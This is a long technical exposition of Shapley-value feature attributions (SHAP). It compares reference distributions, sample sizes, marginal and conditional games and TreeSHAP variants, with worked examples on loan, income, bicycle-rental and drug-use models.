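The loan applicant was a high earner whom the model would reject, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The natural comparison is with applicants who were accepted. The table shows the Shapley values from that comparison alongside those from two general-purpose reference distributions. A positive value means that the feature raises the predicted risk.

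| References | Average output | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the comparison is with all applicants, credit score, income and debt ratio appear to play no part in the rejection. When it is with accepted applicants, they get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The total to explain also grew by 0.09, so some attributions had to increase. But these three features received 0.07 of that growth and recently opened accounts only 0.01, so the new comparison also changed the features' relative shares. An applicant who wants to be accepted next time would learn more from the second row.

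Switching to the uniform distribution changes the top feature from recently opened accounts to address. The effect was larger on the income model, where Merrick and Taly explained a surprisingly low score for a well-educated adult. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, got −0.03 with the data as references and −0.79 with uniform references.

The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the dataset. A value drawn uniformly from the range of capital gains is almost never zero, so nearly every uniform reference was someone with substantial gains. The average output for these references was 0.82, compared with 0.24 for the real data. The explanation is accurate for a comparison with these references, but hardly anyone would want that comparison. A uniform distribution also depends on the scale used to measure a feature, because drawing incomes uniformly is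 different from drawing their logarithms uniformly.

In the bicycle model, by contrast, the three general distributions gave similar results. Temperature had the largest attribution each time, at 47, 50 and 60 rentals.

A dishonest choice of reference data can also substantially distort SHAP explanations, as Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed in work cited by *RelShap* (2026). Readers therefore need to know which references were used to compute an attribution.

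### When the average misleads

Even with suitable references, the mean can hide which features matter most. For the bicycle model, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals at 9 p.m. on a day in May, compared with an average prediction of 151 over the data. Temperature accounted for 47 rentals of the difference and the hour for only 3, so the hour looks almost irrelevant.

In over 60% of the separate comparisons, however, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value. Its attribution was strongly positive against some references and strongly negative against others, and these values nearly cancelled. This makes sense for 9 p.m., which is presumably busier than the middle of the night and quieter than rush hour.

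To keep such patterns visible, they sorted the references into five groups, a number chosen arbitrarily, using k-means clustering, which groups points that lie close together. Each point was the list of attributions against one reference, so references in the same group lead to similar explanations. In one group, with 28% of the references and an average prediction of 28 rentals, the hour's attribution was +140. In another, with 10% of the references and an average prediction of 375 rentals, it was −247.

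The groups for the income model are just as informative. The table shows three of the five features.

| Share of references | Average output | Capital gain | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 |
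| All references | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

More than half of the references are similar to the explained person as far as the model is concerned, so they mainly pull the average attributions toward zero. Nearly all of the −0.03 for capital gain comes from the 4.4% of references in the fourth row. The same pattern dominated the explanation under the uniform distribution, but here we can see how few people it involves. Education gets only −0.01 overall because it counts in the person's favour when they are compared with one large group and against them when they are compared with three smaller ones.

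Clustering shows that the prediction has several explanations, but someone still has to decide which group is the right comparison for the question being asked.

### How many references are enough

In practice, software draws a sample of references, which machine-learning papers usually call the background dataset. Since the attribution of a feature is an average over references, the ordinary confidence interval for a mean applies. If N references give attributions with mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

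m ± 1.96 × s / √N

Merrick and Taly computed these intervals for the bicycle prediction. With 100 references, the hour's attribution was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. The official Kernel SHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100 references, presumably because of running time. When they used the whole test set as references, a year of hourly records, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1.

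These figures imply a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. More references would narrow the interval further but wouldn't reduce that spread. The interval measures how accurately we know the mean and does not indicate whether the mean is a good summary.

When a model has many features, the software must also sample coalitions, which adds a second source of error. The same formula covers both errors if the software draws joining orders independently for each reference. The formula requires an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values, meaning one that is right on average, and Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that Kernel SHAP's estimate is unbiased. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the weights are right and all coalitions are included, but only approximations if coalitions are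 sampled.

Covert and Lee (2021) largely settled this doubt by experiment in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They derived a second, provably unbiased version of the estimator and ran both versions 250 times on a prediction from census data. The original version had almost no bias and much less variance than the second, so they recommend the original. They also found a way to estimate the uncertainty of its results, and showed that the estimates converge faster when each coalition is sampled together with its complement.

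In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much the background dataset affects explanations. They trained a neural network on 31,442 hospital admissions to predict which intensive-care patients would die, and explained its predictions for another 13,476. They drew 100 random background datasets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 patients. Going from 100 to 1,000 patients cut the variance of the attributions by a factor of about 14 for age and about 5 for heart rate, whereas theory predicts a factor of 10. The ranking of features also became more stable, but it still varied between background datasets of 1,000 patients. The most and least important features moved less in the ranking than those in the middle.

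Those rankings summarise thousands of patients. Most disputes about explanations concern single predictions, where the instability can be worse. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and the input fixed and redrew 100 background rows five times. On a credit-scoring dataset of 45,000 borrowers, pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time when the model was a transformer, a type of neural network. On two much smaller datasets the figures were 4.4% and 5.9%. The credit-scoring data had ten features and the software evaluated all their coalitions, so the disagreement there must come from the background rows alone.

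The set of three most important features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows, but in only 19% with 1,600. The attributions themselves moved very little between runs, but several features had nearly equal attributions, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. This matters a great deal to a rejected borrower who sees only the top three reasons, though hardly at all to someone who reads the numbers.

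Some users have found that small samples suffice. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026) applies SHAP to a model of the background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, and reports that using more than 250 references took much more computing without making the results more reliable. According to *RelShap*, it hardly matters whether references come from the training data or the full dataset if both have the same distribution. This is compatible with the findings of Hwang and colleagues, because two large datasets with the same distribution define nearly the same game even if two samples of 100 rows from either one can give different rankings.

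Choosing the rows more carefully can also improve accuracy, with less computation. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm called kernel thinning to select a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches the full data. On five datasets, this reduced the error of the explanations by 20–45% compared with random rows, and random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to be as accurate. However, it doesn't make rankings reliable. When Hwang and colleagues tried it on the credit-scoring data, the top feature still differed between two runs in 32% of comparisons.

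Another shortcut is k-means clustering, which replaces the dataset with, say, 100 cluster centres. Yuan and colleagues mention it as a way to get a representative background. Hwang and colleagues found that it makes explanations very consistent from run to run, but often consistently different from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit-scoring data, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres differed from the full-data explanation in their top three features, compared with 6% of those based on random rows. A cluster centre need not match any real borrower, so the centres form a new reference distribution, and the software computes the Shapley values of a different game. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the references represent the data.

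These checks don't cover uncertainty in the model itself. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* keeps the marginal game and the references fixed and varies the outputs of a decision tree, which may be based on only a few training cases. If 10 of the 30 training cases in one branch had the predicted outcome, the tree outputs 1/3 there. One more case would change the output to 10/31 or 11/31, and the attributions would change too, however many references we had used.

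## Averaging over inputs that share the known features

The marginal game runs the hiring models on women who lift well, although there are none among the applicants. The conditional game avoids this because its v(S) is the model's average output over only the inputs that match the explained input x on the features in S.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe a procedure that makes this definition easier to picture. It starts with the model's average output over the whole dataset, then adds the features one at a time in random order. For each added feature, it deletes every row that differs from x on that feature, recomputes the average, and credits the feature with the change. A feature's attribution is its average credit over all orders.

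In the example of the man who lifts well and the model that hires every man, the average output over all applicants is 0.9. If sex is added first, only men remain and the average rises to 1, so sex gets 0.1 and lifting gets nothing. If lifting is added first, only good lifters remain. They are all men, so the average again rises to 1, and lifting gets the 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 0.05.

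For the stricter model the average starts at 0.5. Deleting the women raises it to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and deleting the poor lifters raises it to 1. Then

φ(M) = ½ [0.556 − 0.5] + ½ [1 − 1] = 0.028

φ(L) = ½ [1 − 0.5] + ½ [1 − 0.556] = 0.472

The table adds the third model, which hires every good lifter. Credit for being male comes first in each cell.

| Game | Male-only model | Model that needs both | Model that hires every good lifter |
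|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.45 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.028 and 0.472 | 0.028 and 0.472 |

The last two models get the same conditional attributions because the conditional game runs them only on actual applicants, and they agree on every one. As a result, lifting gets credit even under a model that doesn't use it, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault.

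### Independent features

If the features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Averaging over matching inputs then gives the same result as drawing the absent features independently of the known ones, so the conditional and marginal games can differ only when the features are dependent.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that a conditional game can come arbitrarily close to any baseline game if the distribution can be chosen freely. In one distribution that works, the features are independent, and each almost always takes its reference value and very rarely its explained value. Conditioning on S fixes the features in S at their explained values and leaves the others almost certainly at their reference values. Choosing conditional expectations therefore determines little about the explanation until someone also chooses the distribution, which is usually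 that of the data.

### Two correlated features

For a linear model with two features, we can work out the effect of dependence exactly. Let f(x₁, x₂) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and let the features be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. If we know only x₁, our best prediction of the other feature is r × x₁. The four coalitions then have the values

v(∅) = β₀

v({1}) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂rx₁

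v({2}) = β₀ + β₂x₂ + β₁rx₂

v({1,2}) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

and the two-player formula gives

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (r/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (r/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, states this result and finds the first term of each attribution intuitive but the second hard to interpret. The first terms are the marginal game's attributions. The derivation suggests reading the second as a net transfer between the features. When x₁ arrives first, it also helps predict x₂, which adds β₂rx₁ to its contribution. This happens in half of the orders, so x₁ gains half of that amount at the expense of x₂. In the other half, x₂ arrives first and gains in the same way. Because the second term is a transfer, it has opposite signs in the two formulas and leaves the total unchanged.

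In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ with correlation 0.8, v({1}) is 0.8 at the input (1,1). The unused feature x₁ therefore gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.6, whereas the marginal game gives them 0 and 1.

The transfer can exceed the amount to be shared. At (3,1) the same formulas give 1.2 to x₁ and −0.2 to x₂, although x₂ is above average and is the only feature the model uses. Given x₁ = 3, the expected output is 2.4, but the actual output is 1. When x₂ is added second, its contribution is therefore negative.

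### The axioms read as properties of the model

Sundararajan and Najmi show what goes wrong in the conditional game when people read the Shapley axioms as statements about f. Their first example has three possible inputs, one of them very rare.

| Probability | x₁ | x₂ | f = x₂² | g = x₁ | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (tiny) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

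The output we explain is f(5,5) = 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the input, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference of 22.5. Each feature's attribution is therefore 11.25, even though f does not use x₁. The same thing happened on the diabetes data, where a linear model used three of the ten features and the other seven still received nonzero attributions.

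They also report a failure of linearity. For the sum f + g, the output is 30 and the average is about 3.5, so each feature gets 13.25. If f is treated as a function of x₂ alone, x₂ is the only player and gets the full 22.5. If g is treated as a function of x₁ alone, x₂ gets nothing. The two attributions to x₂ therefore add up to 22.5, not the 13.25 it gets for f + g.

But this failure depends on changing the players between calculations. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, note that conditional attributions are linear in the model when the features and their distribution stay fixed. If both features remain players throughout, x₂ gets 11.25 from f and 2 from g, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires.

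Leaving an unused feature out of the calculation changes the other features' shares in the conditional game, but not in the marginal game, where the unused feature is a dummy player. This matters for forests, where each tree typically uses only some of the features. An analyst who explains each tree with only its own features as players, and then averages the results, will not get the forest's conditional attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi saw large discrepancies on the diabetes data with just two trees of depth two.

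The failure of demand monotonicity has no such remedy. Let f = 100x₁ + x₂, and let the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) be equally likely, so that the average output is 67.33. For the input (1,0), the attribution of x₂ is

½ [100 − 67.33] + ½ [100 − 100.5] = 16.08

and for the input (1,1) it is

½ [51 − 67.33] + ½ [101 − 100.5] = −7.92

Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution of x₂ by 24. The attribution falls because x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, which adds 100 to the output. The attribution mostly reflects the information x₂ gives about x₁, so anyone who reads it as the effect of x₂ on the output will get the direction wrong.

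### What the game measures when the model is accurate

These results look less strange if we treat the attributions as a description of the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, consider a classifier that has learned the true probability of a label y for every input, so that f(x) = p(y | x). Averaging that probability over the absent features, given the present ones, gives

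v(S) = E[ p(y | X) | X agrees with x on S ] = p(y | the features in S)

If the model is accurate, the value of a coalition, v(S), equals the probability of the label given the known features, and the formula no longer includes the model. A feature then gets credit for what it adds to our ability to predict the label. For an inaccurate model this equality fails, because v(S) is an average of the model's outputs, whatever the labels are.

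Frye and colleagues checked this result on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features recording the use of other drugs. It was right for 82.2% of the people in the test set, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Because there were only ten binary features, they could estimate the conditional averages directly from people who gave the same answers.

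They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and defined a second game, in which a coalition's value was the accuracy of the forest trained on it. Lipovetsky and Conklin did something similar with refitted regressions in 2001. The Shapley values of the second game agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest, averaged over the data.

The agreement supports the theory and suggests that one fixed model can replace a thousand retrained ones for finding which features predict the label. But the comparison used averages over many people, and attributions that agree on average can still differ for individuals. The dataset also had only ten binary features, which makes conditional averages especially easy to estimate.

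### Estimating the conditional averages

With continuous features, the direct method breaks down completely. Suppose that each of the explained input's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data. As soon as any feature arrives, the only matching row is the explained input itself, so v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty coalition. The first feature to arrive gets everything, and since each is equally likely to be first, all n features get the same attribution:

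φᵢ = [ f(x) − average output ] / n

The model's form makes no difference. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give all ten features identical attributions. Body mass index, which has the largest coefficient in the model, would get the same attribution as sex, which the model does not use.

This problem comes from the estimate, not the definition. The linear pair above also has continuous features, but its conditional averages are well defined because we know the distribution. In practice we have only a sample and must decide how to generalise from it.

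One can instead average over inputs that nearly match the known features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, for whom one might average over everyone within 0.025 feet of that height. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear way to choose between them. Near matches also become scarce when a coalition contains many features.

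The other methods fit a model that fills the gaps:

- A normal distribution. If the features are jointly normal, their means and covariances determine every conditional distribution, and the formulas are simple. The estimates can be badly wrong if the features are not normal.
- A copula, which describes how features depend on one another separately from how each is distributed. A Gaussian copula keeps the observed distribution of each feature and borrows only the dependence from a normal distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed this approach for Shapley values in 2019, alongside a normal version and one based on similar rows.
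- A generative model, usually a neural network, that learns to produce plausible values for the absent features given any set of present ones. The explained model then runs on many such samples.
- A surrogate model that learns v(S) directly. It receives an input with some features hidden and learns to predict what the original model outputs for the full input. With squared error as the training loss, its best possible prediction is exactly the conditional average. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) uses a neural network in this way.

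Chen and colleagues also describe training the original model to accept missing features, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists. They consider the generative and surrogate approaches the most promising.

Frye and colleagues compared those two. They measured error as the squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the model's output for the full input, with the input and coalition chosen at random. The true conditional average minimises this error but cannot reduce it to zero, because some features are hidden.

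| Data | Ignoring dependence | Generative model | Surrogate model | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Age of abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate was more accurate every time. It also varied less when retrained and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But each new model needs a new surrogate, whereas one generative model serves every model trained on the same data. We know how close the surrogate came to the truth only on the drug data. On the other three datasets, we can use the errors to rank the methods but not to tell how much error remains.

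### The estimator becomes part of the explanation

If an estimator gives the wrong v(S), the Shapley formula returns the exact Shapley values of a different game. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ at (1,1), for example, the attributions to both features depend on the estimate of v({1}).

| How one estimates v({1}) | Estimate | Attributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 0 | 0 and 1 |
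| Normal distribution, correlation estimated at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Normal distribution, correct correlation of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Exact matches in a sample | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The model, the input and the intended definition are the same in every row. All four pairs of attributions add up to 1, so checking the sum cannot distinguish them. A larger sample of references reduces the estimation error in the marginal game, but in the conditional game more data will not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. An explanation that reports conditional attributions should therefore include the method used to estimate the conditional averages.

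### Confidence intervals

Until recently, users of the conditional game had few ways to estimate the uncertainty of its results. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, September 2026) derives confidence intervals for a feature's importance over a whole population, but not for its attribution in a single prediction. Gnasso knows of no earlier method that gives valid intervals for this game.

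The payoff in Gnasso's game is how accurately the known features predict the model's output. The value of a coalition S is minus the average squared difference between the output f(X) and its conditional average given the features in S. This value rises from minus the variance of the output, when no features are known, to 0, when all of them are.

The method splits the data into three parts and fits a copula on two of them. For each input in the remaining part, it draws values for the absent features from the copula and records how much adding each feature reduces the squared error. It then repeats this with each of the other parts held out. The importance is the mean of these reductions, and the interval is the usual one for a mean. The estimate needs a correction, because squaring the error of an average of B random draws overstates the squared error by the variance of a single draw divided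 by B. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two halves and multiplies their errors together, which removes the bias.

With five independent features and 500 rows, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91–96% of simulated datasets. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for that pair fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not improve it. Coverage was 80% and 88% when the fitted copula had the wrong shape. The intervals are centred on the importance under the fitted distribution, so they leave out the error from choosing the wrong distribution. The method is thus least reliable for strongly dependent features, which are the main reason to prefer the conditional game. Gnasso recommends bootstrap intervals for correlations of about 0.9 or more, or a single importance for the whole group of correlated features.

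Statistical significance in the conditional game is not evidence that the model uses a feature. In another simulation, the model was f = 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 runs. With a marginal version of the same method, x₂ was significant in only 5% of runs.

### What path-dependent TreeSHAP computes

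For decision trees, a fast algorithm appeared to avoid the whole problem of estimation. Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced TreeSHAP in 2018, and its original version, now called path-dependent, needs no data beyond the counts stored in the trained tree. To find v(S), it starts at the root and works downwards:

1. At a split on a present feature, follow the branch that the explained input takes.
2. At a split on an absent feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it.
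3. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.

The algorithm was meant to compute conditional averages, but step 2 uses the wrong weights. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with six rows of data: two at (0,0), one at (0,1), one at (1,0) and two at (1,1). The tree splits on x₁ first. Suppose we know only that x₂ = 0. Three rows match, and two of them have x₁ = 0, so the correct weights for the two branches are 2/3 and 1/3. The algorithm uses 1/2 and 1/2 because half of the six rows go each way at the root. It doesn't use the known value of x₂ to weight these branches because the tree splits on x₂ further down.

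*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) identifies the underlying assumption that the probability of reaching a leaf factors along the path to it. In an email to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg described the assumed distribution as the one "generated by the tree". But the calculation still gives wrong weights in the counterexample, where the tree's distribution is exactly that of the data because the tree has a leaf for each combination of values.

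If the tree splits on x₂ first, the algorithm gets this value right but makes the corresponding error for x₁, so the attributions depend on the order of the splits. Suppose the model outputs 1 at (0,0) and 0 elsewhere, and we want to explain the output at (0,0). The model and the data are both symmetric in the two features.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional game | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Marginal game | 1/3 | 1/3 |
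| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on x₁ first | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on x₂ first | 1/4 | 5/12 |

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, construct a more realistic case, with two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally well on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose splits. Training could plausibly produce either tree, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for each tree on at least 27% of the inputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees that make identical predictions but have attributions of opposite sign for the same feature.

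So the algorithm defines its own game. Filom and colleagues show that its values need not approach those of either the marginal or the conditional game, however much data one has. If the features are independent, its values match those of the marginal game computed from the training data. Like the marginal game, it gives zero to any feature that appears in none of the trees. For the model that hires every man, a tree with a single split on sex, it gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that it roughly followed the marginal attributions but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, which they attribute to trees tending to split on predictive features early.

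A corrected algorithm would have to be either slow or inexact. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the conditional attributions exactly from a dataset is #P-hard, even for decision trees. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

### What the software uses

A second version of TreeSHAP, called interventional, computes the marginal game from a background dataset. In SHAP, the best-known Python package for these explanations, the default setting for tree models has been "auto" since version 0.47, according to the package's documentation. This setting selects the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. It predates the 2026 releases, since SHAP's *Release notes* date version 0.51 to March 2026. Gnasso's description of the marginal game as the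 default in recent releases is therefore right only for users who supply background data. shapiq, another Python package, uses the path-dependent version by default.

Two analysts can thus use the same package to explain the same prediction of the same forest and, because only one of them passed in a dataset, get Shapley values for two different games, neither of which is the conditional game.

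## Should a feature the model does not use receive credit?

The marginal game gives an unused feature no credit, while the conditional game can give it credit if it helps predict the features the model uses. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which is right. More data or better estimators would not settle the argument, because each game satisfies a reasonable principle that the other must violate.

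### Two principles that conflict

Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and both are 1 with probability ½. Janzing and colleagues use this distribution to show that the conditional game credits an unused feature. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ have the same output on every input that can occur. At the input (1,1), both models output 1 and their average output is ½, so there is ½ of credit to divide between the features.

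Both of these principles sound reasonable:

- Unused features get zero.
- Models that agree on all the data get the same explanation.

The first principle and efficiency together require the explanation of f to give ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂, and the explanation of g to give 0 to x₁ and ½ to x₂. The second principle requires the two explanations to be identical, so no method can satisfy both principles and efficiency.

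This argument doesn't use coalitions or the Shapley formula, so dividing the credit another way would not help. Dropping efficiency would not help much either, because the only explanation that would then satisfy both principles gives every feature zero credit.

The marginal game satisfies the first principle and gives the two features credits of ½ and 0 for f, and 0 and ½ for g. The conditional game satisfies the second principle and gives each feature ¼ for both models.

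Exact copies are rare in real data, but the conflict arises whenever the features obey some equation. Frye and colleagues consider n features that depend on only d underlying quantities, apart from a little noise. Such features satisfy n − d equations. Rearranging each equation gives an expression that equals zero on the data, and adding that expression to any input of the model doesn't change its outputs on the data. So every model belongs to a large family of models with different formulas but the same outputs on real inputs. Shapley values from the conditional game are the same across the whole family, while those from the marginal game generally differ.

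Nearly identical features also cause problems. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and typically differ by about 0.001. The outputs of the models f = x₁ and h = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) then typically differ by about 0.1 on the data and are equal at the input (1,1). Their rounded attributions at that input are as follows:

| Model | Marginal game, x₁ and x₂ | Conditional game, x₁ and x₂ |
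|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| h = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | 101 and −100 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) generalize this in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their outputs on the data. Models that are close by this measure have similar conditional explanations. Their marginal explanations can be unstable, as with f and h, or not even well defined, as with f and g, which give the same outputs on the data but have different explanations. Marginal explanations become stable if the distance also counts differences on the mixed inputs on which the marginal game runs the model.

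When a lender retrains its model, the new model might make almost the same predictions as the old one and still produce different reasons for rejecting the same applicant. This matters for any company that retrains its model regularly.

### Inputs as causes of the output

The best-known argument for the marginal game comes from Janzing and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. The thing to explain is the model as a technical system, and in that system the inputs cause the output.
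2. To find out what some inputs contribute, we imagine setting them to their explained values and leaving the other inputs alone.
3. Setting an input by hand does not affect the other inputs, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that the value of a coalition should be

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x on the features in S, X on all the others) ]

which is the marginal game. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it.

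In the hiring example, suppose an auditor picks an applicant at random and enters "good lifter" in the form, whatever the truth is. The applicant is still a woman with probability 0.1, so the average output of the male-only model is still 0.9. The marginal game uses this average. If the auditor instead learns that the applicant really is a good lifter, the applicant must be a man, and the average output rises to 1, which is the value the conditional game uses.

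Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the values entered into the model. Their argument therefore relies only on the fact that the entered values determine the output, not on how sex and lifting ability affect each other in the world. One of their aims was to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with more accurate conditional averages, which they considered a step in the wrong direction.

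The third step is correct, and the conclusion follows if one accepts the first two. But a defender of the conditional game can agree that inputs cause outputs and still reject the second step, because asking what a feature's value tells us about the output does not require imagining that anyone sets that value.

### Two weaker arguments for the marginal game

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests. They generated random linear models of three normally distributed features, one of them unused, and then models of ten features with three unused. In a third test, they randomly picked four of the 561 features in a smartphone sensor dataset of 10,299 rows and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time measuring how far the attributions were from αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is the feature's coefficient. The marginal attributions were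 closer than the conditional ones.

The tests are poor evidence for the marginal game, because the formula they use as the correct answer is exactly what the marginal game gives for a linear model. The marginal game's only errors came from sampling, whereas the conditional game's results had to differ from the formula whenever the features were dependent. The tests do show how much the two games' results can differ.

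Rozenfeld attacks the conditional game directly, arguing that it treats correlation as causation. With two features, suppose first that x₁ influences x₂. An explanation that respects this order adds x₁ first, so x₁ gets v({1}) − v(∅) and x₂ gets the rest. If x₂ influences x₁, the order is reversed. The conditional Shapley values are the average of these two explanations. For f = x₂ with correlation 0.8 at (1,1), the calculation is:

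| Assumed direction | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x₂ influences x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Average, which is the conditional game | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional game invents causal links in both directions between every pair of correlated features, and is therefore fundamentally flawed.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Any two-player Shapley value averages over the two orders of the players, and computing v({1}) = 0.8 requires only the joint distribution of the features. A high x₁ can make a high x₂ more likely even if x₁ does not influence x₂. The objection does hold against interpreting conditional attributions as the effects of changing a feature.

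### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to the marginal game is that it runs the model on inputs unlike anything in the data. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". Training controls a model's outputs only near the training data, and a neural network's outputs in particular can be erratic elsewhere. In their example, the marginal game replaces the absent pixels of a handwritten digit with those of another digit, and the resulting image is usually not a digit.

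Replacing missing features with values from another row can also create unrealistic inputs in tabular data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are present and the third comes from another row, the product is almost certainly wrong, and the model was not trained on any such input. Rozenfeld gives another example of an unrealistic combination, a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence.

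Rozenfeld had called this a practical matter because it depends on sparse data and on how a model extrapolates. Three months later, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) used an example to show how serious it can be. In it, x₁ is standard normal, and x₂ is 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model's output is a line with a bend at zero. If the slope is 1 below zero and 2 above it, and the explained input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, then the output is 4 and the average output is 0.40, which leaves 3.60 to divide between the two features.

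Several models fit this bent line, and they differ only for combinations that cannot occur, such as a positive x₁ with x₂ = 0. A formula with a product term, x₁ + x₁x₂, continues both straight segments past the bend. A finely grown decision tree that splits on x₂ first continues each segment as a flat line. Another tree can fit the same data without using x₂ at all. Rozenfeld's formulas, and the definition of the conditional game, give these attributions:

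| Model | Marginal game, x₁ and x₂ | Conditional game, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a product term | 3.30 and 0.30 | 3.00 and 0.60 |
| Tree that splits on x₂ first | 2.40 and 1.20 | 3.00 and 0.60 |
| Tree that splits only on x₁ | 3.60 and 0 | 3.00 and 0.60 |

The third model ignores x₂, so a marginal attribution of zero is informative. The difference between the first two rows is much harder to use. Both models use x₂, but its share is four times as large in one as in the other because of outputs that neither model will ever produce for a real input.

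A simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the same effect on rankings. It compares a model with an altered version that differs only away from the data, so both have a test error of zero. The marginal game ranks feature 1 highest at every data point for the original model, but ranks feature 2 above feature 1 at more than half of the points for the altered one.

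How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether the strange inputs could ever occur. A woman who lifts well may one day apply for the moving job, but a feature defined as the product of other features will always equal that product.

### Explaining outliers

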